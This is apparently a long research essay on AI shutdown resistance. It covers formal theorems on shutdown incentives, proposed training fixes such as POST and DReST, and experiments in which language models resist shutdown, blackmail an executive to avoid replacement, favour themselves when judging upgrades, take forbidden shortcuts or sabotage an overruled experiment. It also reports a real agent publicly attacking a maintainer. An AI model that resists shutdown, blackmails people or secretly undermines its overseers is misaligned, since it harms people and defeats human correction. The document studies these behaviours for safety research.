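- When two gambles offer the same two prospects, it favours the gamble with the higher chance of the better one.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between prospects to which it is indifferent.
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step and judges its present actions by that prediction.
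- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

His First Theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The chess program prefers 6,000 wins to none, so by the third assumption it prefers a 0.95 chance of 6,000 wins to a 0.7 chance. Preventing the press loses it nothing here, so it would try to do so even if the preference were worth only a thousandth of a win.

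Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed. His Third Theorem adds that agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to cause or prevent a press later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. He proves these results for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers, so a designer can't avoid them just by building a system without a utility function.

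Thornley uses the theorems to look for solutions. An agent that will definitely not tamper with its button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. For each condition, he asks whether designers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether doing so would help. After a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. Thorstad's agent that respects requests to stop violates the sixth condition, but Thornley argues that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train.

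### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects. His agents have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a history of states and actions. A chess program of this kind would prefer 6 wins to 5 if it runs for one day, and 6,000 wins to 5,000 if it runs for 1,000 days. It would have no preference between running for one day with 6 wins and running for 1,000 days with 6,000.

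This lack of preference is more robust than indifference. If the program were exactly indifferent between the two lives, one extra win in the longer life would make it prefer that life. Under POST, the program would still have no preference, so the designer doesn't have to calculate compensation or keep it up to date.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When a POST agent can pick the length of its life, it picks at random and then does as well as it can within that length. This alone wouldn't reassure an operator, because the agent might happen to pick the longer life and lock the door.

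The safety argument depends on a further theorem, in which Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a property he calls Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility but treats the probabilities of different trajectory lengths as fixed.

| | Wins if shut down today | Wins if it runs for 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6,000 |
| Lock the door | 0 | 5,994 |

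Locking the door is never better than leaving it unlocked, whatever fixed probabilities the program gives the two columns. The original program locked the door because this raised the probability of the second column from 0.7 to 0.95, and the neutral program ignores that change.

The agent may still delay shutdown for other reasons. It would move to a locked building if the move also gave it a faster processor and more wins at every length. If the lock took no time to fit, the agent would have no reason either to fit it or to leave it off.

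### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to produce this behaviour, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent collects coins in the same small environment many times in succession and earns less for lengths it has already chosen often. On run i, a coin of value c earns

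λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the largest total value of coins the agent could collect at this length.

Suppose λ is 0.8, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one on its first run. On the second run, the multiplier is 0.89 for the short length and 1.12 for the long one. After ten short runs in a row, the multipliers are 0.33 and 3.05. Dividing by m stops the long length from earning more just because it has more coins. Every run looks the same to the agent, so it can't alternate between lengths, and it does best by choosing at random.

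Two measures show how well the training has worked:

Neutrality = −(sum over lengths of P(length) × log₂ P(length))

Usefulness = sum over lengths of P(length) × (expected coins at that length ÷ most possible at that length)

When an agent chooses between two lengths, Neutrality is 1 if it splits its choices evenly, 0.72 if it splits them 80–20, and 0 if it always chooses the same length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural-network agents on gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. The agent shuts down after a set number of moves unless it steps on a button that delays the shutdown. They trained the agents with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, and repeated each run five times. The default agents earned the value of each coin, with no discount for repeated lengths. The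 table gives average results on boards the agents had not seen in training.

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were far more neutral, but they still favored some lengths over others. With two lengths, a Neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of them about 79% of the time. Their higher Usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from fitting the training boards too closely, since the default agents had done better on those boards.

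They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice. In 1,000 test prompts, the default version always chose the best long option. The DReST version chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. On another 100 prompts, a model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer to let it run longer. The default version did so 91% of the time and the DReST version 47%.

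A LessWrong post on a newer version of the experiments, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a more direct test of whether models will accept losses to avoid shutdown. In each of 500 prompts, the model could make a longer life more likely. Doing so raised its expected score overall but lowered its score for every possible lifespan, so a neutral agent should never do it.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after training | Prompts on which this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
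|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62, 0.30 | 59.4%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.42, 0.23 | 53%, 0% |

The trained Qwen model would almost never accept the loss if it always took its most likely option, but it would accept the loss about three times in ten if it sampled from its probabilities, as language models often do. Llama's improvement is also harder to interpret, because after training it tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so gave it a better score at every length. Part of what it learned may have been to avoid options that influence shutdown.

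Helper programs are a problem for this approach too. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers concedes that POST doesn't rule out building other agents if they help at every length. He expects that exact copies would also be neutral and that non-neutral agents would be hard for the original to train and control. He also thinks a neutral agent wouldn't accept losses to hide them from people. The chess program's helper is simple enough to write without training, so only this last point applies to it.

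### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents forgo gains that need more time. He compares them to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for it, he will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores the effect of paying on his chance of going to jail. In Thorstad's gridworld, which has two coins, an agent has two moves and can press a button to get three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent often doesn't press it. Both get the maximum Usefulness score, because Usefulness compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the same number of moves. Adding coins that can be reached only with the extra moves makes the neutral agent's loss arbitrarily large.

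Suppose the chess program's electricity contract ends tonight, and renewing it for 1,000 days would take as long as winning one game. The neutral program compares renewing with not renewing as if its lifespan were the same either way. Not renewing gives it 6 wins rather than 5 in a one-day life, and 6,000 rather than 5,999 in a 1,000-day life. So it doesn't renew, and gives up 5,993 wins.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. According to the LessWrong post, they chose it because an agent that maximised its total coins would have to prefer longer lives, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that a neutral agent can be useful in the ordinary sense, because it acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it will run. If the chess program assigned probability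 0.7 to running for 1,000 days, it would still study openings that would help it next year. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this but haven't yet.

Their answer covers long-term planning, but Thorstad's objection still applies when staying on is part of the job. An operator can renew the chess program's contract, but a delivery robot far from anyone has to recharge its own battery. If the designer counts a flat battery as the end of a history, a neutral robot may keep delivering until its battery runs out. If only the operator's shutdown ends a history, the robot has a reason to recharge, because it can then deliver more parcels in any history longer than one charge. The designer can reduce the loss by carefully defining what ends a history.

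Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a backstop for agents that have learned bad goals. It would be a poor backstop if training agents to satisfy POST reliably were as hard as training them to have good goals. Thornley thinks training for POST is easier because trainers can see how long each run lasts and so reward the right behaviour accurately. Nobody has yet compared POST with other conditions to see which holds up best in unfamiliar situations.

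### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving a system the final goal of being shut down. The system does useful work as a means to that end, for example because its operator has promised to switch it off when it finishes a task. One possible utility function is

U = γᵀ if the system shuts down after T days, and 0 if it never does

Suppose the daily discount factor γ is 0.99 and the operator promises to shut the chess program down once it has won 100 games. At 6 wins a day, the shutdown comes after about 17 days and is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84, to the program. If refusing to play means that it never shuts down, the program plays, and it has no reason to stop the operator from shutting it down.

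The goal could also serve as a tripwire, like Martin and colleagues' negative rewards, because a system that found a way to escape human control would shut itself down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) says that an agent with Martin and colleagues' design "will seek to shut down immediately if possible", and the same is true of an agent with this goal. The operator therefore has to keep the switch out of the system's reach to get any work from it.

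Soares and colleagues raised the worry that the program will misbehave in order to be switched off. Suppose it could do something alarming today that had a 0.9 probability of making the operator shut it down at once. If that failed, it could still win its 100 games, finishing a day late. Misbehaving is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.83, or about 0.98, which is better than 0.84.

The program doesn't value causing harm, so it would ask to be switched off if that worked. But an operator who always agreed wouldn't get any chess played. If he refused, the program would have a reason to try something he couldn't ignore. It might also delete its own backups so that nobody could restart it.

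Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is not so serious and that the approach is promising. If the operator responded to misbehaviour by pausing the program for 30 days and then setting the same task again, misbehaving would be worth about 0.62, and the program would do better to play chess. This works only if the program expects him to restart it. The more harm it did, the less likely he would be to restart it, so serious harm could be a better way to get shut down permanently than a minor offence.

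### What each approach requires

| Approach | What the designer must specify | What performance it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | What counts as safe shutdown, and what the system would have achieved without a press | Good planning for a likely shutdown, and a quarter of the expected wins if the program builds the arm |
| Same-length preferences | What ends a history, and roughly the best possible result at each length | Gains that depend on running longer, such as 5,993 wins when the contract ends |
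| Shutdown as the goal | What counts as shutdown, and which work earns it | All work after the agreed task, or as soon as the system can reach its switch |

Shutdown is hard to define. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system controlling heavy machinery on a building site. Stopping at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built might require parts of the system to run for days. Their model assumes that designers already have a utility function for safe shutdown, which they admit is unrealistic.

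DReST may also make training less efficient, because each agent repeats the same environment 32 times while a default agent could be learning from new ones. This did little harm in the gridworlds, where the DReST agents passed the default agents' Usefulness on the test boards within 10 million steps. The small language model, however, took considerably longer to reach full Usefulness with DReST than with the default reward.

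Compensation and the shutdown goal are easiest to apply to a system whose utility function a designer can write directly. Designers of trained systems can choose the rewards but can't be sure what goal the system will learn. DReST has the advantage that trainers can calculate its rewards from the length of each run and the coins the agent collected, without knowing what the agent expects or values.

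## Testing whether an existing system avoids shutdown, and why

Investigators can't read a utility function off a trained language model, so they have to infer its motives from its behaviour. Shutdown resistance, meaning behaviour that prevents or delays shutdown, can have at least five causes. The model may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off, or it may have misunderstood conflicting instructions. Training may have given it a habit of finishing whatever it starts. It may be continuing a story like those written about rogue AI. Or it may value running for its own sake.

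### What a test has to vary

An instrumental motive depends on the continuation value, V, so a test should change V and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The investigator can make continued operation useless for the task, promise a successor that will finish the work equally well, or wait until no task is left. Each change brings V to about zero, and a system with only an instrumental motive should then stop resisting shutdown. The investigator should also vary how clearly the instructions put shutdown first, because when a model is told both to finish and to stop, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

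| Explanation | No task left | A trusted successor will finish | Clear order to put shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Resistance stops | Resistance stops | Resistance falls if obedience has enough weight |
| Unclear instructions | Resistance stops | Little change | Resistance stops |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Resistance may continue |
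| Imitation of text about AI | Depends on how the scene reads | Depends on how the scene reads | Depends on how the scene reads |
| Survival valued for itself | Resistance continues | Resistance continues | Resistance falls if obedience has enough weight |

Jan Leike and colleagues built an early test in 2017, before language models could act on their surroundings. In their off-switch gridworld, an agent must cross a square on its way to a goal, and the environment stops it there half the time. A button away from the direct route disables the interruption. Because the interruption halves the agent's chance of reaching the goal, an agent that scores only for reaching it should accept a detour to the button that loses up to half the goal's value. The designers wanted an agent that would ignore the button. They knew why an agent pressed it because they had written the reward, whereas researchers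 studying language models have to guess.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known shutdown test of language models. According to Thorstad, their 2026 study gave 13 models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that fetching the next problem would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

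The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to comply with shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if this interfered with its current task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

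For a model whose only goal is to finish the list of problems, the chess argument would predict the high rates of resistance seen without an instruction to allow shutdown. Shutdown would stop the model from finishing, and nothing in its instructions counts against resisting. But a model that just follows its latest unfinished order would also resist. The drop from 67% to 2% shows that Grok 4 could follow a shutdown order, and that much of its earlier resistance depended on how it ranked two orders from the same user.

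An earlier round of the experiment produced a similar pattern. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and in 7 of 100 with one. The models also resisted more when told they would never run again. Palisade labelled this survival behaviour, but an instrumental motive would have the same effect. Like the chess program facing a one-day pause, a model that expects to restart may lose little by stopping, while one that will never run again cannot finish its remaining work.

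Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think the study supports much more than that. It used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

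### Clearer instructions and finished work

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) rebuilt the maths test at Google DeepMind to look for the cause. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted it as compliant only if its next action was to fetch the problem that would trigger its shutdown.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
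|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% isn't directly comparable with Palisade's reports that Gemini models rarely resisted, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay, whereas Palisade counted successful resistance. In many of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's non-compliant runs, the model was trying to save its results or submit its answers early, without refusing to shut down.

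They also read the model's written reasoning. When the model received only the warning, its reasoning in every non-compliant run included a statement that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. The reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89% of the far fewer non-compliant runs with one. In a comment on the post, one of the investigators compares the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that the voice is part of the puzzle.

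The clarified instructions both put shutdown first and told the model to keep fetching problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept shutdown. The same wording removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarified wording worked less well, even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried it in their version of the test. They think the models could therefore have a mild preference for survival, but that the test is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

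In the replacement condition, Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the news that the model would be replaced to instructions that already produced full compliance. The result shows only that a more serious threat didn't bring the resistance back. It doesn't support Thorstad's conclusion that explaining the reason for a shutdown also eliminates resistance. It still counts against a strong wish to survive, which should have been most visible under that threat.

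The last condition in the table distinguishes the explanations better. Once the model has submitted its answers, V is zero for the task, but a system that valued survival would still lose as much by shutting down as before. All three models complied every time. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs rules out failure rates close to the original ones, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

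The maths test therefore gives little sign that the model values survival for its own sake. Commenters on the post debate at length a separate question, whether the test shows instrumental convergence. One of the investigators distinguishes a narrow version, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop the task it has just received, from a general version, in which training has made it preserve itself whatever the task. He thinks the narrow version and instruction-following explain all the results. A critic replies that the narrow version is the one the theory predicts. A system could conclude anew in each session that it should stay on, without having a goal that persists between sessions.

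The critic is right about the theory, since the chess program's reason to lock the door also comes entirely from its task. But the investigator's distinction matters for control, because an operator can limit a goal that comes from the prompt or rank it below obedience, as the clarified instructions did. A sentence in the prompt might not be enough if the goal came from training and persisted across sessions. The critic doubts that operators can foresee every instrumental action they would need to forbid.

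### Facing replacement

A different experiment seems to show resistance with no task at stake. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed models in simulated companies where they could read and send emails. In the best-known case, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the team's finding that, among 16 models, some from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so the rates describe how models act when they must either cause harm or accept replacement or failure.

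Another version of the experiment had no conflict of goals. The model had no explicit goal, and according to the emails, its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. A system that cares only whether its goal is achieved, by itself or by another system, has no instrumental reason to resist a better successor with the same goal, so this looks like evidence against instrumental reasoning.

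But the program would welcome the replacement only if it believed the emails. Some of the models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's priorities, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. Others hardly considered the replacement and reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few immediately declared self-preservation critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the models' behavior came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. Letting the model check its successor for itself would remove that distrust.

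### Continuing a familiar story

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later investigated why the company's own models had done this (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). They considered three possible causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which Claude had no tools. In an unfamiliar scene where it could act, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining from predicting huge amounts of human text, including science fiction about AI that turns on people.

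In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. A new name doesn't change how much of the task remains or what a successor would do, so a calculation of V can't explain the difference. But a model that predicts how a character would behave would be expected to act differently when the character changes.

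Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with fiction about AI systems that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The fiction wasn't about blackmail or written to resemble the tests. This supports the imitation account, though not conclusively, because the stories might change what the model values as well as which character it imitates.

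Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar scenes had surprisingly little effect, lowering its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, achieved the same improvement, even though the assistant was never in danger of replacement in those conversations.

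*Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version of the post on Anthropic's website, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail on this test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to it up to 96% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenes resembling the test, some of which offered the assistant a way to avoid being shut down. They found that such training can lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour on tests that look different. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The perfect scores of models without such training are therefore better evidence of good behaviour in general.

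### Judging one's own replacement

A model that has learned to deny wanting to survive might still favour itself when it makes a decision. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* by asking 23 models about software upgrades. Each model was given the same performance figures twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which a model recommended keeping the old system when in the old system's role and installing the new one when in the new system's role.

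Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. A model that answered both questions at random would score 25%, but it would also reverse itself in the opposite direction equally often, and Migliarini and colleagues report that such opposite reversals almost never happened. The models were most inconsistent when the new system improved on the old one by less than 2 points. They cited switching costs and proven reliability when placed in the old system's role, but dismissed the same concerns when placed in the new system's role.

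An instrumental motive explains this poorly. If the goal is to serve the company well, the better system does more to achieve it, and V is negative apart from the switching costs, which are the same in both roles. The models may instead be playing the part the prompt gave them and arguing for whichever side they are on. Migliarini and colleagues tested for this by asking models to judge as outsiders. Models usually made the same choices as outsiders that they made in the replacement's role. Those with high scores departed from these choices mainly when they were the system in use. The bias therefore comes mostly from resisting replacement, although role-playing could also produce this pattern, since a lawyer might argue harder for a client who stands to lose a job.

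They then varied the prompt for two versions of one model, Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering.

| Added to the prompt | Self-preservation rate, standard version | Self-preservation rate, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a refined version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
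| Put the company's utility first | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Describing the replacement as a refined version of the same model lowered both rates. A system might respond this way because it expects the refined version to share its goals, or because it regards that version as itself, as the models trained by Hao and Ho did. The reasoning version's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs, so its smaller changes are unreliable. Its lower rate after the word "evaluation" may still matter, because a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested will look safer than it is.

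A low score doesn't prove good judgement either. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with worse results. Such a model would be easy to switch off, but its choice wouldn't be based on the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two models trained on scenes about replacement, which may have taught it to accept being replaced.

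### Changing one incentive at a time

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closest to the design the theory requires. They gave ten models seven office tasks on a simulated computer. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. In one task, the model had to complete its analyses before the machine it was working on shut down. Most of the others concerned budgets, accounts or maintenance. Eight conditions changed the incentives, usually one at a time, and each condition had 210 runs.

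| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden but useful | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vague policy | 14 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

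Comparing the two conditions that permitted the shortcut isolates the effect of usefulness from that of obedience. Models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. When policy forbade the shortcut, making the task impossible without it raised the count from 4 to 37. Dramatic language had no such effect, which is some evidence against the idea that models mostly imitate stories, at least in ordinary office work.

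Models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, though their true rates could still be nearly 2%. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models and a blocked procedure, 13 of 18 runs ended in the shortcut. Reminding the models of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an official way to report that the task was stuck. The effect of the reporting option resembles what the theory suggests, that an agent facing shutdown may have a better alternative than resistance if someone provides one.

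Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that instrumental incentives partly explain the behaviour, but they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the records confirmed, the model tried the official procedure before turning to the shortcut. A planner that preferred to follow policy but valued the task more would act this way, and so would a model with a trained habit of finishing tasks.

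Those two explanations are hard to separate because both depend on whether the shortcut helps finish the task. A test could separate them by providing a successor that will complete the analyses equally well. A planner that values finished analyses would then have no reason to keep its own machine running, but a model with a habit of finishing its own work would still try to do so. The habit might also persist when the analyses are no longer useful to anyone. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not report a condition in which another system would finish the maths problems, so their results leave this question open too.

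### When a means becomes an end

The evidence for survival as a final goal is weak so far, but training could in principle produce such a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how training can reward a means as if it were an end. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, but people choose partly for what they expect to happen later. Someone who dislikes vegetables may pick them over ice cream to be healthy. If the training method treats each choice as a report of immediate enjoyment, the learned function will reward vegetables as if she liked them for their own sake.

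The example has three states. An agent in the common state earns 0 points per step. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and enters the instrumental state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can move to the terminal state, which earns M points and returns it to the common state, or stay in the instrumental state indefinitely, losing another point every step.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 20. The agent does best by making round trips, which take 102 steps on average and earn 19 points each, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except in the instrumental state, which it scores at +1 because people like to see the agent get there. Under the learned reward, a round trip earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses a real point every step,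 which is the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues measure the mixture by a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant, the learned reward is

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

where a state's value is what the agent can expect to earn from there on, compared with its long-run average. In this example the instrumental state is worth 18.6 points more than the common state, almost as much as the terminal state's 19.8, because reaching it is the slow part. A β of a little over 6% is enough to make the agent stay. Their first theorem shows that however small β is, the same failure follows if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards can produce a β of 1, if people compare single steps and judge them by value.

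In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key that completes the level. One agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward gave it points for being nearly finished and completing the level would have stopped those points.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a system that people want to shut down. Suppose trainers want a robot to walk to its switch and turn itself off, and the learned reward gives 1 point for each step spent beside the switch and 20 points once for switching off. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting beside the switch forever is worth 100 points, so a reward learned from the trainers' wish for a shutdown leads the robot never to turn itself off.

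The robot values being near the switch, and staying on is still a means to that, although they present the example as self-preservation treated as an end in itself. Survival would be an end if the learned reward rewarded the system for staying on. That could happen if people preferred states in which an assistant was still available because it would be useful tomorrow, and the learned reward captured that preference but not the reason for it. Such an assistant would have a positive V even after its last task. The models in the maths test could have shown this by resisting shutdown after submitting their answers, but none did.

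Developers can also directly train a model to prefer self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) does this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. In these examples, an assistant treats its continued operation as worth preserving. The trained models argued against shutdown, replacement and similar changes in conversations of up to eight turns, across 36 new scenarios. One conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation contained clear advocacy but no refusal or deception.

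The arguments the models learned were about unfinished work, accumulated context and working relationships, which all sound like instrumental reasons. A model's explanation of its own resistance is therefore poor evidence of its motive. If the stated reason is that it must finish a report, the investigator can finish the report and see whether the model still resists shutdown.

A simple choice between two options is no better as evidence of motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes a small model choose between the words "keep" and "stop" in invented shutdown scenes, and warns that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. It also cites experiments in which models acted to preserve another model. A system that valued only its own survival would gain nothing by this. A system might do it because it expected the other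 model to help with its task, or because it had learned from stories that AI systems stand together.

### Newer models and a real incident

By 2026 the original blackmail test had become much less informative about Claude models, so investigators began looking for other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In one, the model was a research assistant whose team had overruled its objection to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in 8 more. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in a single run, but most interfered openly in at least some runs.

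The model's survival wasn't at stake there, so a system can act against its operator without trying to avoid shutdown. Lynch and colleagues found similar sabotage in a scenario where the agent did face shutdown. They warn that their rates can't be used to rank the models, because while searching for failures, they adjusted the scenarios to particular models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a statement that the scenario might be a test.

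A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort any simulation's results in either direction. It may have lowered the reasoning model's score in the replacement test, but in the maths test it seems to have encouraged Gemini to treat shutdown as a puzzle to solve. The problem may be growing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report from June 2026, reports that the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment and remarked significantly more often that it might be in an evaluation.

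Real incidents are less artificial, but their causes can be just as hard to establish. Lynch and colleagues describe one involving an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions and tools for personal use. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a programming library, and one of the library's maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision.

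The dispute was over a piece of code, not a shutdown, so the incident is evidence that an agent may pressure a person to get its work accepted, but not evidence of a drive to survive. An agent that persistent might also resist being shut down before the maintainer accepted its code. To find out, investigators would have to compare how it responds to shutdown before and after he accepts the code.

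*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not the probability that a system will resist shutdown. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and the systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. The reviewers also point out that responsible investigators may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour under fully realistic conditions, because a realistic test of escape from control would have to give the system a real chance to escape.
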